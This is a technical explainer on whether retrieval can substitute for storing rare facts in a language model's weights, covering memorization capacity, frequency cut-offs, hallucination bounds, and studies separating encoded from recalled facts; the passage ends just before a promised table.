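# Retrieval as a substitute for storing rare facts in a language model's weights

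## How a language model gets a fact: from its weights or from a document

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how the text continues. It can answer a factual question from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, or from a document that other software fetches when the question comes in. Fetching text from outside the model and placing it in the model's input is called retrieval. Researchers call what a model can state from its weights alone its parametric knowledge, and they call a test closed-book when the model has no document to read.

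Weights are expensive to enlarge and slow to correct, whereas anyone can add a page to a collection of documents. One proposal is therefore to keep language, reasoning and common facts in the weights, and to leave rare facts, which few training documents state, to documents the model can retrieve. In the strong version of this proposal, retrieval is a substitute that makes it unnecessary to store rare facts in the weights, while in a weaker version it is a complement that works better alongside stored knowledge than in place of it.

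### What training rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty, called the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the training objective as the average of this penalty over the training text, E[−log p(x)]. Training is a very long series of small changes to the weights, each of which slightly lowers the penalty on the text at hand.

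A fact here has a subject, a relation and a value, as in "this journal, founded in, 1911". Mallen and colleagues (2022) use the same form in *When Not to Trust Language Models* and turn these triples into questions with templates like "In what city was [subject] born?" In running text, almost all the information specific to the fact is in the value, because ordinary English already makes "founded in" likely after a journal's name and a year likely after "founded in".

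Suppose a model has learned only this much and spreads its probability evenly over a hundred plausible years. Its log loss on "1911" is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. A model that has stored the year and gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. Storing the year therefore lowers the loss by roughly 4.5, but only when a sentence with this fact turns up. This reduction recurs throughout training if the fact appears in a hundred thousand documents, but barely changes the average loss if it appears in three.

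Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that a fact's expected contribution to the weight updates is proportional to its frequency in the training text, and that later updates from more common material can overwrite the few updates from a rare fact. They add that a generic guess is often good enough to lower the loss. For example, a model can do fairly well by predicting that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, without storing anything about that person.

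### Why most facts are rare

The number of mentions a subject gets falls steeply with its popularity rank, in a pattern Badhe and colleagues describe as approximately Zipfian. In the textbook form of Zipf's law, the number of mentions is inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth most popular subject gets a tenth as many mentions as the first. If a million subjects followed this law and the top one had a million mentions, the first thousand would get about half of all mentions, while the least popular half million would have two or fewer each.

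A plausible reason for this uneven coverage is that writers draw on earlier writing. A famous poet gets biographies, school lessons, travel guides and quizzes, all of which later writers can use, while a small journal gets a catalogue entry and perhaps a line in an obituary. Gathering text from other sources does not help much, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions in five collections, including Wikipedia and several large web scrapes. The rank correlations between the collections were between 0.87 and 0.97.

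Researchers measure a fact's rarity in two main ways, and neither is exact. Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The counting took about three weeks on a 128-core machine, and only a third of the 300 matching documents they sampled and read by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Mallen and colleagues used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which they call popularity. Page views are easy to collect and are available even when a company keeps its training data secret. But they measure interest in the subject, not how often a particular fact appears, and a fact about a very famous person can still be rare, such as the name of a grandmother who is mentioned in only one book.

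With either measure, closed-book accuracy falls as facts get rarer. In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, BLOOM, a 2022 open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had roughly ten relevant training documents and more than 55% of those that had ten thousand. To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers also tested human annotators who had the relevant text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This suggests that rare facts are easy enough to read off a page, which favors the proposal.

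### One question by both routes

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models, "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" Few people outside computer science have heard of Kalai, and none of the models searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles and years, and wrongly named Harvard and MIT as the university. The correct title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and Kalai completed the thesis at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

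All three answers look like machine-learning thesis titles because the training text contains many such titles, but those examples don't reveal this particular one. Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary when no pattern would let someone work it out, as with birthdays. They prove that a model fresh from next-token training should give false answers about such facts at a rate at least about equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. Later training can teach a model to reply "I don't know", but that doesn't supply the title.

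A model can also get a fact from a document, using a collection of texts set up before anyone asks a question. This collection is called the document store, and it can be anything from a small database to the open web. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) made theirs by splitting Wikipedia into 21 million passages of a hundred words each. Their paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its usual abbreviation, RAG. When someone asks a question, it becomes a query. The retriever, the system that picks which texts to fetch, then ranks the passages by how well they match the query.

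Retrievers commonly rank passages by shared words or by learned embeddings. BM25, the standard method based on shared words, needs no training and gives more weight to words that few passages contain, so the surname "Kalai" counts for much more than "title". With learned embeddings, one neural network turns every passage into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for the query, and the retriever takes the passages whose lists have the largest inner product with the query's list. Embeddings can match different wordings of the same idea, which a word search can miss. For example, the reference list of the paper by Kalai and colleagues labels the entry "PhD Thesis", so a search for the word "dissertation" would miss it.

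The software then joins the best passages to the question, and the model writes its answer with both in its input. Lewis and colleagues let several passages contribute, each weighted by the probability that the retriever gives it, which rises with its inner product with the query:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

where the sum runs over the top few passages. If the thesis entry is among them, the model has only to copy the title.

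Retrieval can also fetch the wrong passage. Mallen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for the occupation of Michael Shelley, a singer-songwriter. The model answered correctly from its weights, but when retrieval gave it a passage about an applied mathematician of the same name, it based its answer on that passage. If the search finds nothing useful, the model has to rely on its weights and may guess, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues do not regard search as a cure for false answers.

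A language model still uses facts stored in its weights when it has a passage to read. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question in one test set, the system built by Lewis and colleagues answered correctly 11.8% of the time. In another experiment, when the system wrote about Hemingway's novels, it relied on a particular passage for the first token of a title such as *The Sun Also Rises* but needed none for the rest. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence that a system with retrieval got the fact from the document.

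### Three arrangements under one name

Writers use "retrieval-augmented" for systems that differ in what their training did to the weights, and the proposal looks different under each.

The simplest arrangement adds retrieval to a model that has already been trained. Mallen and colleagues did this by placing a Wikipedia paragraph next to each question. An earlier version is kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues described in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). It stores the contexts in a text collection along with the word that followed each one. To predict the next word, it finds the most similar stored contexts and combines the words that followed them with the model's own prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues found it most helpful for rare patterns such as names and facts. Adding retrieval this way leaves the weights unchanged, so they still hold any rare facts the model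 had stored, and this frees no capacity.

Retrieval can also be used during training. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained a retriever together with a model that fills in blanked-out words, favoring documents that made the missing words easier to predict. A few months later, RAG (Lewis and colleagues) took a generator that had already been through its main training and added retrieval during fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks. RETRO, introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), was usually trained from scratch with retrieval, and matched GPT-3 on a standard collection of text with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used retrieval in both the main training and fine-tuning. With 11 billion parameters and 64 training examples, it beat a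 540-billion-parameter model by almost 3 points on a question-answering test.

In these systems, a useful document lowers the loss on a fact even if the weights don't store it, so there is less to gain from storing it. The model can still store it, however. When Borgeaud and colleagues switched off retrieval in a trained RETRO model, its predictions were only slightly worse than those of an ordinary model. Their measure averages over all kinds of text and could hide much worse predictions on rare facts, but it provides no evidence that RETRO's weights stored much less than an ordinary model's.

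The remaining arrangement deliberately leaves facts out of the weights. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), the model writes a database query with an entity and a relation whenever it needs a value, and the training procedure excludes the looked-up value from the loss. This is the only arrangement in which the training method removes the reward for memorizing. It is the closest to the full substitution proposal and by far the least common. Results from the other arrangements are only partly relevant to it, because a finished model that does well with retrieval can still use all its stored knowledge to interpret the question and notice a strange passage.

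In the most careful recent comparison, *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of text, then gave them document stores of varying size. They describe retrieval as a complement to learning in the weights and say its value depends on the task, the amount of training and the measure of success. But they added retrieval after training, so the study does not test what happens when training leaves the facts out.

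### Rare facts and common misconceptions

Models give some false answers because people often write them, not because the facts are rare. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call these answers imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA*. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave the uninformative answer that you smash a mirror. Lin and colleagues contrast imitative falsehoods with failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123, when the correct answer is 152,643.

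Log loss is lowest when a model forecasts text accurately, whether or not the text is true. If 80 out of 100 documents complete a sentence about broken mirrors with the superstition, the forecast with the lowest loss gives the superstition a probability of 0.8. A model can therefore repeat a falsehood because it has learned its training text well. In the 2021 tests, larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at learning what people write. Kalai and colleagues note that later stages of training have since reduced such errors.

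The training text contains too little about a rare fact, and a single good page can supply what is missing. Common misconceptions are a different problem because the training text discusses them often, much of it is wrong, and a search may well return more of the same. Success with retrieval on obscure birthdays is therefore little evidence that it would work on superstitions. Similarly, how well a model avoids repeating superstitions is a poor measure of what it has stored about obscure people.

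### The five premises

The case for leaving rare facts to documents rests on five claims, each of which needs evidence of its own.

1. Rare facts are costly to keep in the weights. If they took up little room, or if larger models absorbed them anyway, there would be little reason to move them.
2. Retrieval supplies them. The fact has to be somewhere in the document store, and the retriever has to find it among people and things with similar names.
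3. Moving rare facts out changes what training demands of the weights. The hope is that this frees room for other things. It might also weaken what can be called truthfulness pressure, the part of the training signal that makes true statements more probable than false ones.
4. The documents are reliable. On an obscure subject there may be one page, which nobody has checked.
5. The model uses the documents well. It has to take the value from a good passage and disregard a bad one, including in a knowledge conflict, where a retrieved document disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge.

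## What it costs to keep a rare fact in the weights

The first premise is that a rare fact takes up room in the weights that could be better used for something else. Both the fact and the room can be measured in bits. Picking one value out of k equally likely ones takes log₂ k bits, and log loss is also in bits if the logarithms are base 2. A model that gives each of a hundred possible years equal probability has a loss of 6.6 bits on the correct year, which is the 4.6 from the earlier example converted to bits.

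### Facts that nothing else implies

A model that has learned to multiply can work out all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen or stored them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) uses this example to distinguish memorization from generalization. Similarly, one grammar rule about verb endings covers thousands of verbs. A journal's founding year is different, because a model can't work it out from the other things it knows.

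Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls such a fact incompressible because nobody could derive, compute or infer its value from other known facts or from the regularities of language. The idea resembles Kalai and colleagues' "arbitrary fact", but it concerns storage rather than error.

Background knowledge can still narrow the range of possible answers. Li notes that a founding year almost certainly falls between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 candidates, or 9 bits to store. Other facts leave less to store. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small models on a commercial table of ten million companies and then asked them about companies missing from the training data. The models could sometimes give a company's longitude if its name contained a region, and could guess the rough size of its capital from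 whether it was a fruit shop or an investment company. A model therefore has to store only the part of a fact that the rest of its knowledge does not already imply.

Better training methods do not seem to reduce that part. They have helped general skills a great deal, and one estimate, known as the Densing Law, is that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If obscure facts followed this trend, accuracy on Li's test questions would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

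### How many bits a parameter holds

The best-known measurement comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated up to 20 million fictional biographies. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, so the amount of information is known exactly. Each person carries 47.6 bits, counting a random choice of pronoun but not the name. The researchers trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on only these biographies. They then added up the loss on the names and values alone and calculated how many bits a model must have stored to get a loss that low.

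When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters can store 2 billion bits, which is enough for at most about 220 million founding years at 9 bits each if the model stores nothing else, including its knowledge of English.

Language models store less information per parameter when each fact appears less often in training. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity halved to about 1 bit per parameter. It fell much further when Allen-Zhu and Li added junk biographies, so that seven-eighths of the training text described people who came up less than once on average. The models learned almost nothing about those people, but with 100 exposures, capacity for the useful biographies dropped by a factor of 20. Raising the exposures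 to 1,000 almost made up for the loss. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography took much less compute and cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Filler that repeated the same thousand biographies did no harm, so the harm came from the mass of facts that were each too rare to learn. Much of the web also contains such facts.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits. Models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters stored more as the dataset grew, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubled the size of the weights in memory but raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The two studies differ in data, model size and length of training, and neither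 isolates the cause of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. At the higher rate, the billion parameters would hold about 400 million founding years.

Lu and colleagues used real facts, first from the company table and then from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts from which it could reproduce 95% exactly. Capacity rose linearly with model size. It also rose with the number of passes over the data, leveling off at around 1,000. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models memorized almost nothing reliably. Extrapolating from models of at most half a billion parameters, they estimated that memorizing all 15 billion Wikidata triples would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes.

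This estimate covers more knowledge than Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Seven billion parameters hold 14 billion bits, which is less than one bit for each Wikidata triple. Lu and colleagues' figure is about 67 parameters per fact, far more than the nine or so that a founding year would need at 1 bit per parameter. This is partly because many Wikidata values, such as names, are longer than a year, and partly because Lu and colleagues gave no credit for partly stored values. A trillion parameters is no longer unusual, and Li's set of open models goes up to 1.6 trillion. The hundred passes are harder to achieve than the model size, because a model usually sees most of its training text once.

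Networks also waste room by storing redundant facts separately. Lu and colleagues trained models to give a company's registration number from its name and the name from the number. Each fact implies the other, yet storing both took as much room as storing two unrelated facts. The same happened with the longitudes of two companies and the difference between them. Only closely matched attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, shared room. The information in a fact is therefore only a lower bound on the room it takes, and a model may store the same information several times over.

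### Which facts a full model keeps

Suppose a fact carries b bits and comes up n times in the training text. A model that has not stored it loses b bits each time, or n × b in total. A model that has stored it loses almost nothing, but has used b bits of capacity. The net saving is

n × b − b = (n − 1) × b

Storing a fact in the weights takes as many bits as it saves each time the fact comes up. The net saving is therefore 999 times the bits stored for a fact that comes up a thousand times, and zero for a fact that comes up once.

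Training does not directly penalize a model for using capacity, but once the weights are full, storing another fact takes room from something else. Storing a b-bit fact that appears n times in training saves n × b bits of loss. The saving per bit of capacity is (n × b) / b = n, so long and short facts save the same amount per bit if they are equally common. A full model gets the lowest loss by keeping facts in order of frequency, most common first, until the room runs out. The frequency at which that happens is the cut-off.

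Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, turned this argument into a theorem that includes the competition from ordinary text. They compare an ideal learner to someone packing a knapsack, who fills it with whatever is worth most for its weight. The loss on web text falls with capacity M roughly as M^−α, so the benefit of one more bit for web text shrinks as M^−(α+1). A fact is worth storing only if it comes up often enough to beat that benefit:

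cut-off frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

To test the formula, they mixed 10,000 synthetic biographies of varying frequency into web text and noted the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. The loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. On PopQA, the question set of Mallen and colleagues, the popularity a fact needed for models to answer accurately also fell roughly as a power of model size in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though at different rates.

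Whether a model learns a rare fact depends on the fact's share of the training text, since longer training repeats everything else too. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 biographies, which made up a fifth of the total. After the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, its accuracy on them was still close to zero. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, the biographies needed roughly 15 million bits and the model could hold about 140 million. The model had room for them, but using that capacity for the web text always reduced the training loss more.

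Removing facts from the training data can therefore increase the number a model learns. When Gu and colleagues trained a larger model with all 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero. It rose to 23.5% when they kept a random quarter of the biographies and to 37.5% when they kept half, because each remaining biography took up a larger share of the text. This is some of the most direct support for the proposal, although the discarded facts were no rarer than the ones they kept.

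Lu and colleagues also found that when they trained a model on two kinds of fact at once, the more frequent kind crowded out the other. When they trained on one kind after the other, the second erased the first. A model that could name who wrote 76% of the books in a set could name none of the writers after further training on the longitudes of companies. Learning to classify the sentiment of product reviews also reduced the number of facts a model could hold, so facts and skills draw on the same capacity.

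### Text that models memorize after one reading

Real networks do not follow the cut-off exactly, and they memorize some text they see only once. The derivation assumes that the model is full and divides its capacity in the best possible way. Training does not compare the possible uses of that capacity, and whatever an update leaves in the weights stays there until later updates overwrite it.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) shows this with random sequences of zeros and ones, which no model can predict from patterns. Larger models needed fewer presentations to memorize a sequence, and large enough ones needed only one. Models already trained to memorize random sequences also memorized new ones faster. For real text, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced memorized passages, some of them rare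 in the training text, through the training of the Pythia models, a family of open models made for research. Much of the memorization happened very early, before the models had learned basic patterns of language. Updates from other text opposed the rare passages less than they opposed the frequently repeated ones, which may be why the rare ones stayed memorized.

However, completing a passage word for word does not prove that a model stored it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) identified 1,000 sequences that a model with about a billion parameters could complete from the first 25 tokens. When the model was retrained without any exact copies of them, it could still complete a significant fraction. Many of the 1,000 sequences came from software licenses, which exist in many near-copies. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a large dataset and found that models trained on it completed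 passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. Reports that models memorize text after one reading are therefore most convincing when the text is random, and a founding year is closer to a random string than to a license.

### The singleton rate

Limited capacity is one reason models get rare facts wrong. The theorem mentioned earlier, which links false answers to the share of facts that appear exactly once, concerns another reason. It would hold even for a model with unlimited capacity.

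The proof builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two other people. The last two statements are singletons, meaning each is the only one about its person, so the singleton rate is 0.2. Turing's estimate is that about a fifth of further statements would be about people the text hasn't mentioned. A model trained on this text has no information about those people's birthdays. If it produces such statements as often as real text does, nearly all of them will be false, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

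Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the first version under simplifying assumptions. The training documents are independent samples, contain no errors and state at most one fact each. The facts follow no pattern, and no unseen fact is much more likely to be true than the rest. The model is also calibrated, meaning that the things to which it gives a certain probability turn up in real text about that often. The later version by Kalai and colleagues covers questions, and allows "I don't know" as an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

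error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. Take 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are singletons, and a perfectly calibrated model. The bound is then 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or an error rate of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method can do almost this well, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this example. For small samples the theorem is empty: with the ten statements above, the third term alone is about 15.

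The theorem's bound covers errors about people who never appeared in the training data, and the singletons only indicate how many such people there are. A model could memorize every singleton perfectly and the bound would be the same. A larger sample doesn't necessarily help either. Kalai and Vempala point out that under Zipf-like distributions, the fraction of things that appear exactly once often stays constant as a dataset grows.

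The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear several times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala's example is the titles of research articles, which appear in reference lists, résumés and indexes, but which models used to make up. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, and note that this would justify looking facts up even in a database built entirely from the training text. For facts that the training text never contained, retrieval helps only if someone adds new documents.

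Calibration is the assumption that a developer can most easily give up. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is a poor model of real text. Next-token training pushes δ toward zero, because training is not finished if rescaling the model's probabilities would still lower the loss. In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that false statements rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. Deliberately making the model less calibrated, by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, halved the false statements in some cases. Later stages of training can have a similar effect, although tests that give no credit for "I don't know" work against it.

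### Predicting recall from model size and topic frequency

The capacity experiments mostly used small models and artificial data. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for a similar pattern in models that people use. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex index, to rural school dropout prevention, with 32. An automated service compared the details of each reference with library records, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. Together these checks gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

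For 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | 32 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1.2 million works |
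|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores across models and topics. Model size accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and topic frequency adds 18. Within a single family, size alone explains 74% to 94% of the variation in the models' average scores, but some of those fits rest on only three models. Much of the remaining variation comes from training. Two models with the same number of parameters could differ by as much as 0.23.

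Scores rise gradually with frequency, with no sharp jump at a cut-off, as expected when each topic mixes well-known papers with obscure ones. The papers that models got right fit the idea of a cut-off better. The median citation count among correct references was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. At the bottom of the scale, models filled in templates. Qwen3 8B produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

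In this formula, ten times as many parameters have the same effect as about 1,600 times as many works on a topic, whereas in Gu and colleagues' experiment they made up for facts being 14 times as rare. The two measures of frequency are not equivalent, because a new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts rather than repeating old ones. The number of works therefore greatly overstates how much more often any one fact appears. The scores may also overstate the models' recall, because the models chose which references to give and probably chose the ones they had learned best. The study is correlational, and it was done without access to the models' training text.

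Smith and colleagues also used the formula to estimate how large a model would have to be to do well on a rare topic. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, though the rounded coefficients above give closer to 33 trillion. Either figure is roughly a hundred times the size of the largest model used in the fit, so the exact number means little. They recommend retrieval for topics this rare.

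## Missing from the weights, or stored and not recalled

Accuracy alone cannot show why a model gets a rare fact wrong. Suppose someone asks which bassist formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and the model gives the wrong name. The right answer is Bobby Paterson. The model may never have encoded this fact in its weights, or it may have encoded it but be unable to recall it for this question, even though it could complete the sentence about the founders in the band's Wikipedia article.

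Limited capacity explains only the errors in which a fact is missing from the weights. A fact that the model stores but cannot recall already takes up room there, so a document that helps with such a fact aids recall rather than supplying missing information.

### How WikiProfile separates the two

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test built to tell these cases apart. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including the one about the bassist.

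Two of the ten questions test encoding. One gives the model the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and asks it to continue. The other gives the same text but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. The text before the answer averages 116 words and never contains the answer.

Four questions, asked with little or no context, test what Calderon and colleagues call knowledge. Two are direct questions, which ask for the item that comes later in the article (the bassist), and two are reverse questions, which ask for the item that comes first (the band). Each pair has one question in wording close to the article's and one in everyday wording. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

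Each model answered every question eight times, and another model marked the answers. The grade for a question q is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The researchers ran the knowledge questions with and without thinking, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. They always tested encoding without thinking, so a model could not pass by reasoning its way to the answer.

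### What large models encode and recall

Thirteen models gave about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but failed to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. In these two models, far more of the facts were encoded but not recalled than were missing from the weights.

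Small models encode fewer facts. Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled without thinking rose from about 14% to 40%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves what it stores but not necessarily what it can access. However, the larger models also had many more encoded facts to recall. The share of encoded facts that were recalled rose greatly with size, from 6% for the smallest model to 24% at 4 billion parameters, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion.

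The comparison most relevant to rare facts is between articles in the bottom fifth by page views and those in the top fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed articles and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% and 84.6% without thinking. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts that it both encoded and recalled:

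least-viewed: 0.945 × 0.633 = 60%
most-viewed: 0.995 × 0.846 = 84%

If the model had encoded the facts from the least-viewed articles as often as the others, the first figure would have risen only to 63%. Encoding therefore accounts for about 3 points of the 24-point gap between the two groups, and recall for the other 21.

### How much the definitions contribute

Some of this contrast comes from the definitions. To encode a fact, a model has to pass at least one of two questions, but to know it, the model has to pass all four of four. Suppose a model passes each question about a popular fact with probability 0.95 and each question about a rare fact with probability 0.85, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.05² = 99.8% of the popular facts and 1 − 0.15² = 97.8% of the rare ones. It would know 0.95⁴ = 81% of the popular facts and 0.85⁴ = 52% of the rare ones. The 10-point gap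 on single questions becomes a 2-point gap in encoding and a 29-point gap in knowledge, although storing and recalling are not separate abilities in this imaginary model.

A model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the true distortion is smaller than it would be if the results were independent. GPT-5's results give some idea of its size. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only 65%. Someone who only wants the bassist's name would therefore see GPT-5 fail to recall about 17% of the encoded facts, about half the 35% given by the strict definition. That share is still substantial, and larger than the 5% of facts that GPT-5 had not encoded at all.

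The multiple-choice questions are separate evidence that models store facts they cannot produce. Almost every model did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when it had to write the answer, but none did noticeably worse when it could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link between band and bassist in both directions. A simpler explanation is that the options include the band's name, so the model can check whether Paterson belongs to that band in the direction it learned, from band to bassist. Under either explanation, the fact is in the weights, and the model can recall it when the input includes the right name.

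### Thinking before answering

Thinking gives the model no new documents, so any improvement must come from what the weights already hold. In models trained to use it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, compared with about 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall from 63% to 83% for facts from the least-viewed articles and from 85% to 96% for facts from the most-viewed, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 12.5.

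Calderon and colleagues consider three ways this could happen. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by chance. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts. Or it might bring up related material that leads the model to the stored answer, much as a person remembers a name by thinking about where they heard it.

The first explanation does not fit the models trained to think, because they became more likely to give the right answer in nearly all eight attempts. It may fit Gemma 3, which has no such training and was only instructed to reason step by step. The Gemma models of 4 billion parameters and above became more likely to answer correctly at least once, but less likely to answer correctly in most attempts.

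The second explanation is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues argue that inference should work about equally well for encoded and unencoded facts, and that questions about their facts take only one step to answer. But a fact that is easy to infer is also easier to complete from the article's text, so it is more likely to count as encoded. The difference in recovery rates is therefore evidence for recall over inference, but not proof.

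Thinking also requires extra computation. The leading models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only with thinking, but a model cannot reliably predict which questions need it. Using it on every question adds computation even when the model could have answered immediately.

### Questions chosen for their obscurity

Li's test, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, seems to support the opposite conclusion, that models lack many rare facts. It sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers of 200 using six reference models, which range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question goes into the tier of the weakest reference model that answers it correctly, and questions that all six get wrong go into tier 7. One tier 1 question asks for the capital of Norway, while one in tier 7 asks what the river Bolshaya Khopa, in Russia's Arkhangelsk region, flows into (the Soyana).

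All questions in the top three tiers come from Wikidata or records of computer scientists. For a scientist, the model has to name the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming only the research area earns half a point.

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

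The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). It predicts 24% accuracy for a model with a billion parameters and 72% for one with a trillion, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reanalyzed the first version of the study. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers or places had the same name. They also showed that the study's best-known result, its estimates of closed models' sizes, depended heavily on the scoring. Their corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But in every version of the analysis they tried, newer models still did no better than older ones of the same size. Li, who had produced the study in about four days with AI agents, accepted the criticisms.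 The fitted line above comes from the revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers and excludes 89 faulty questions.

Several models took both tests. The table gives percentages, all without thinking:

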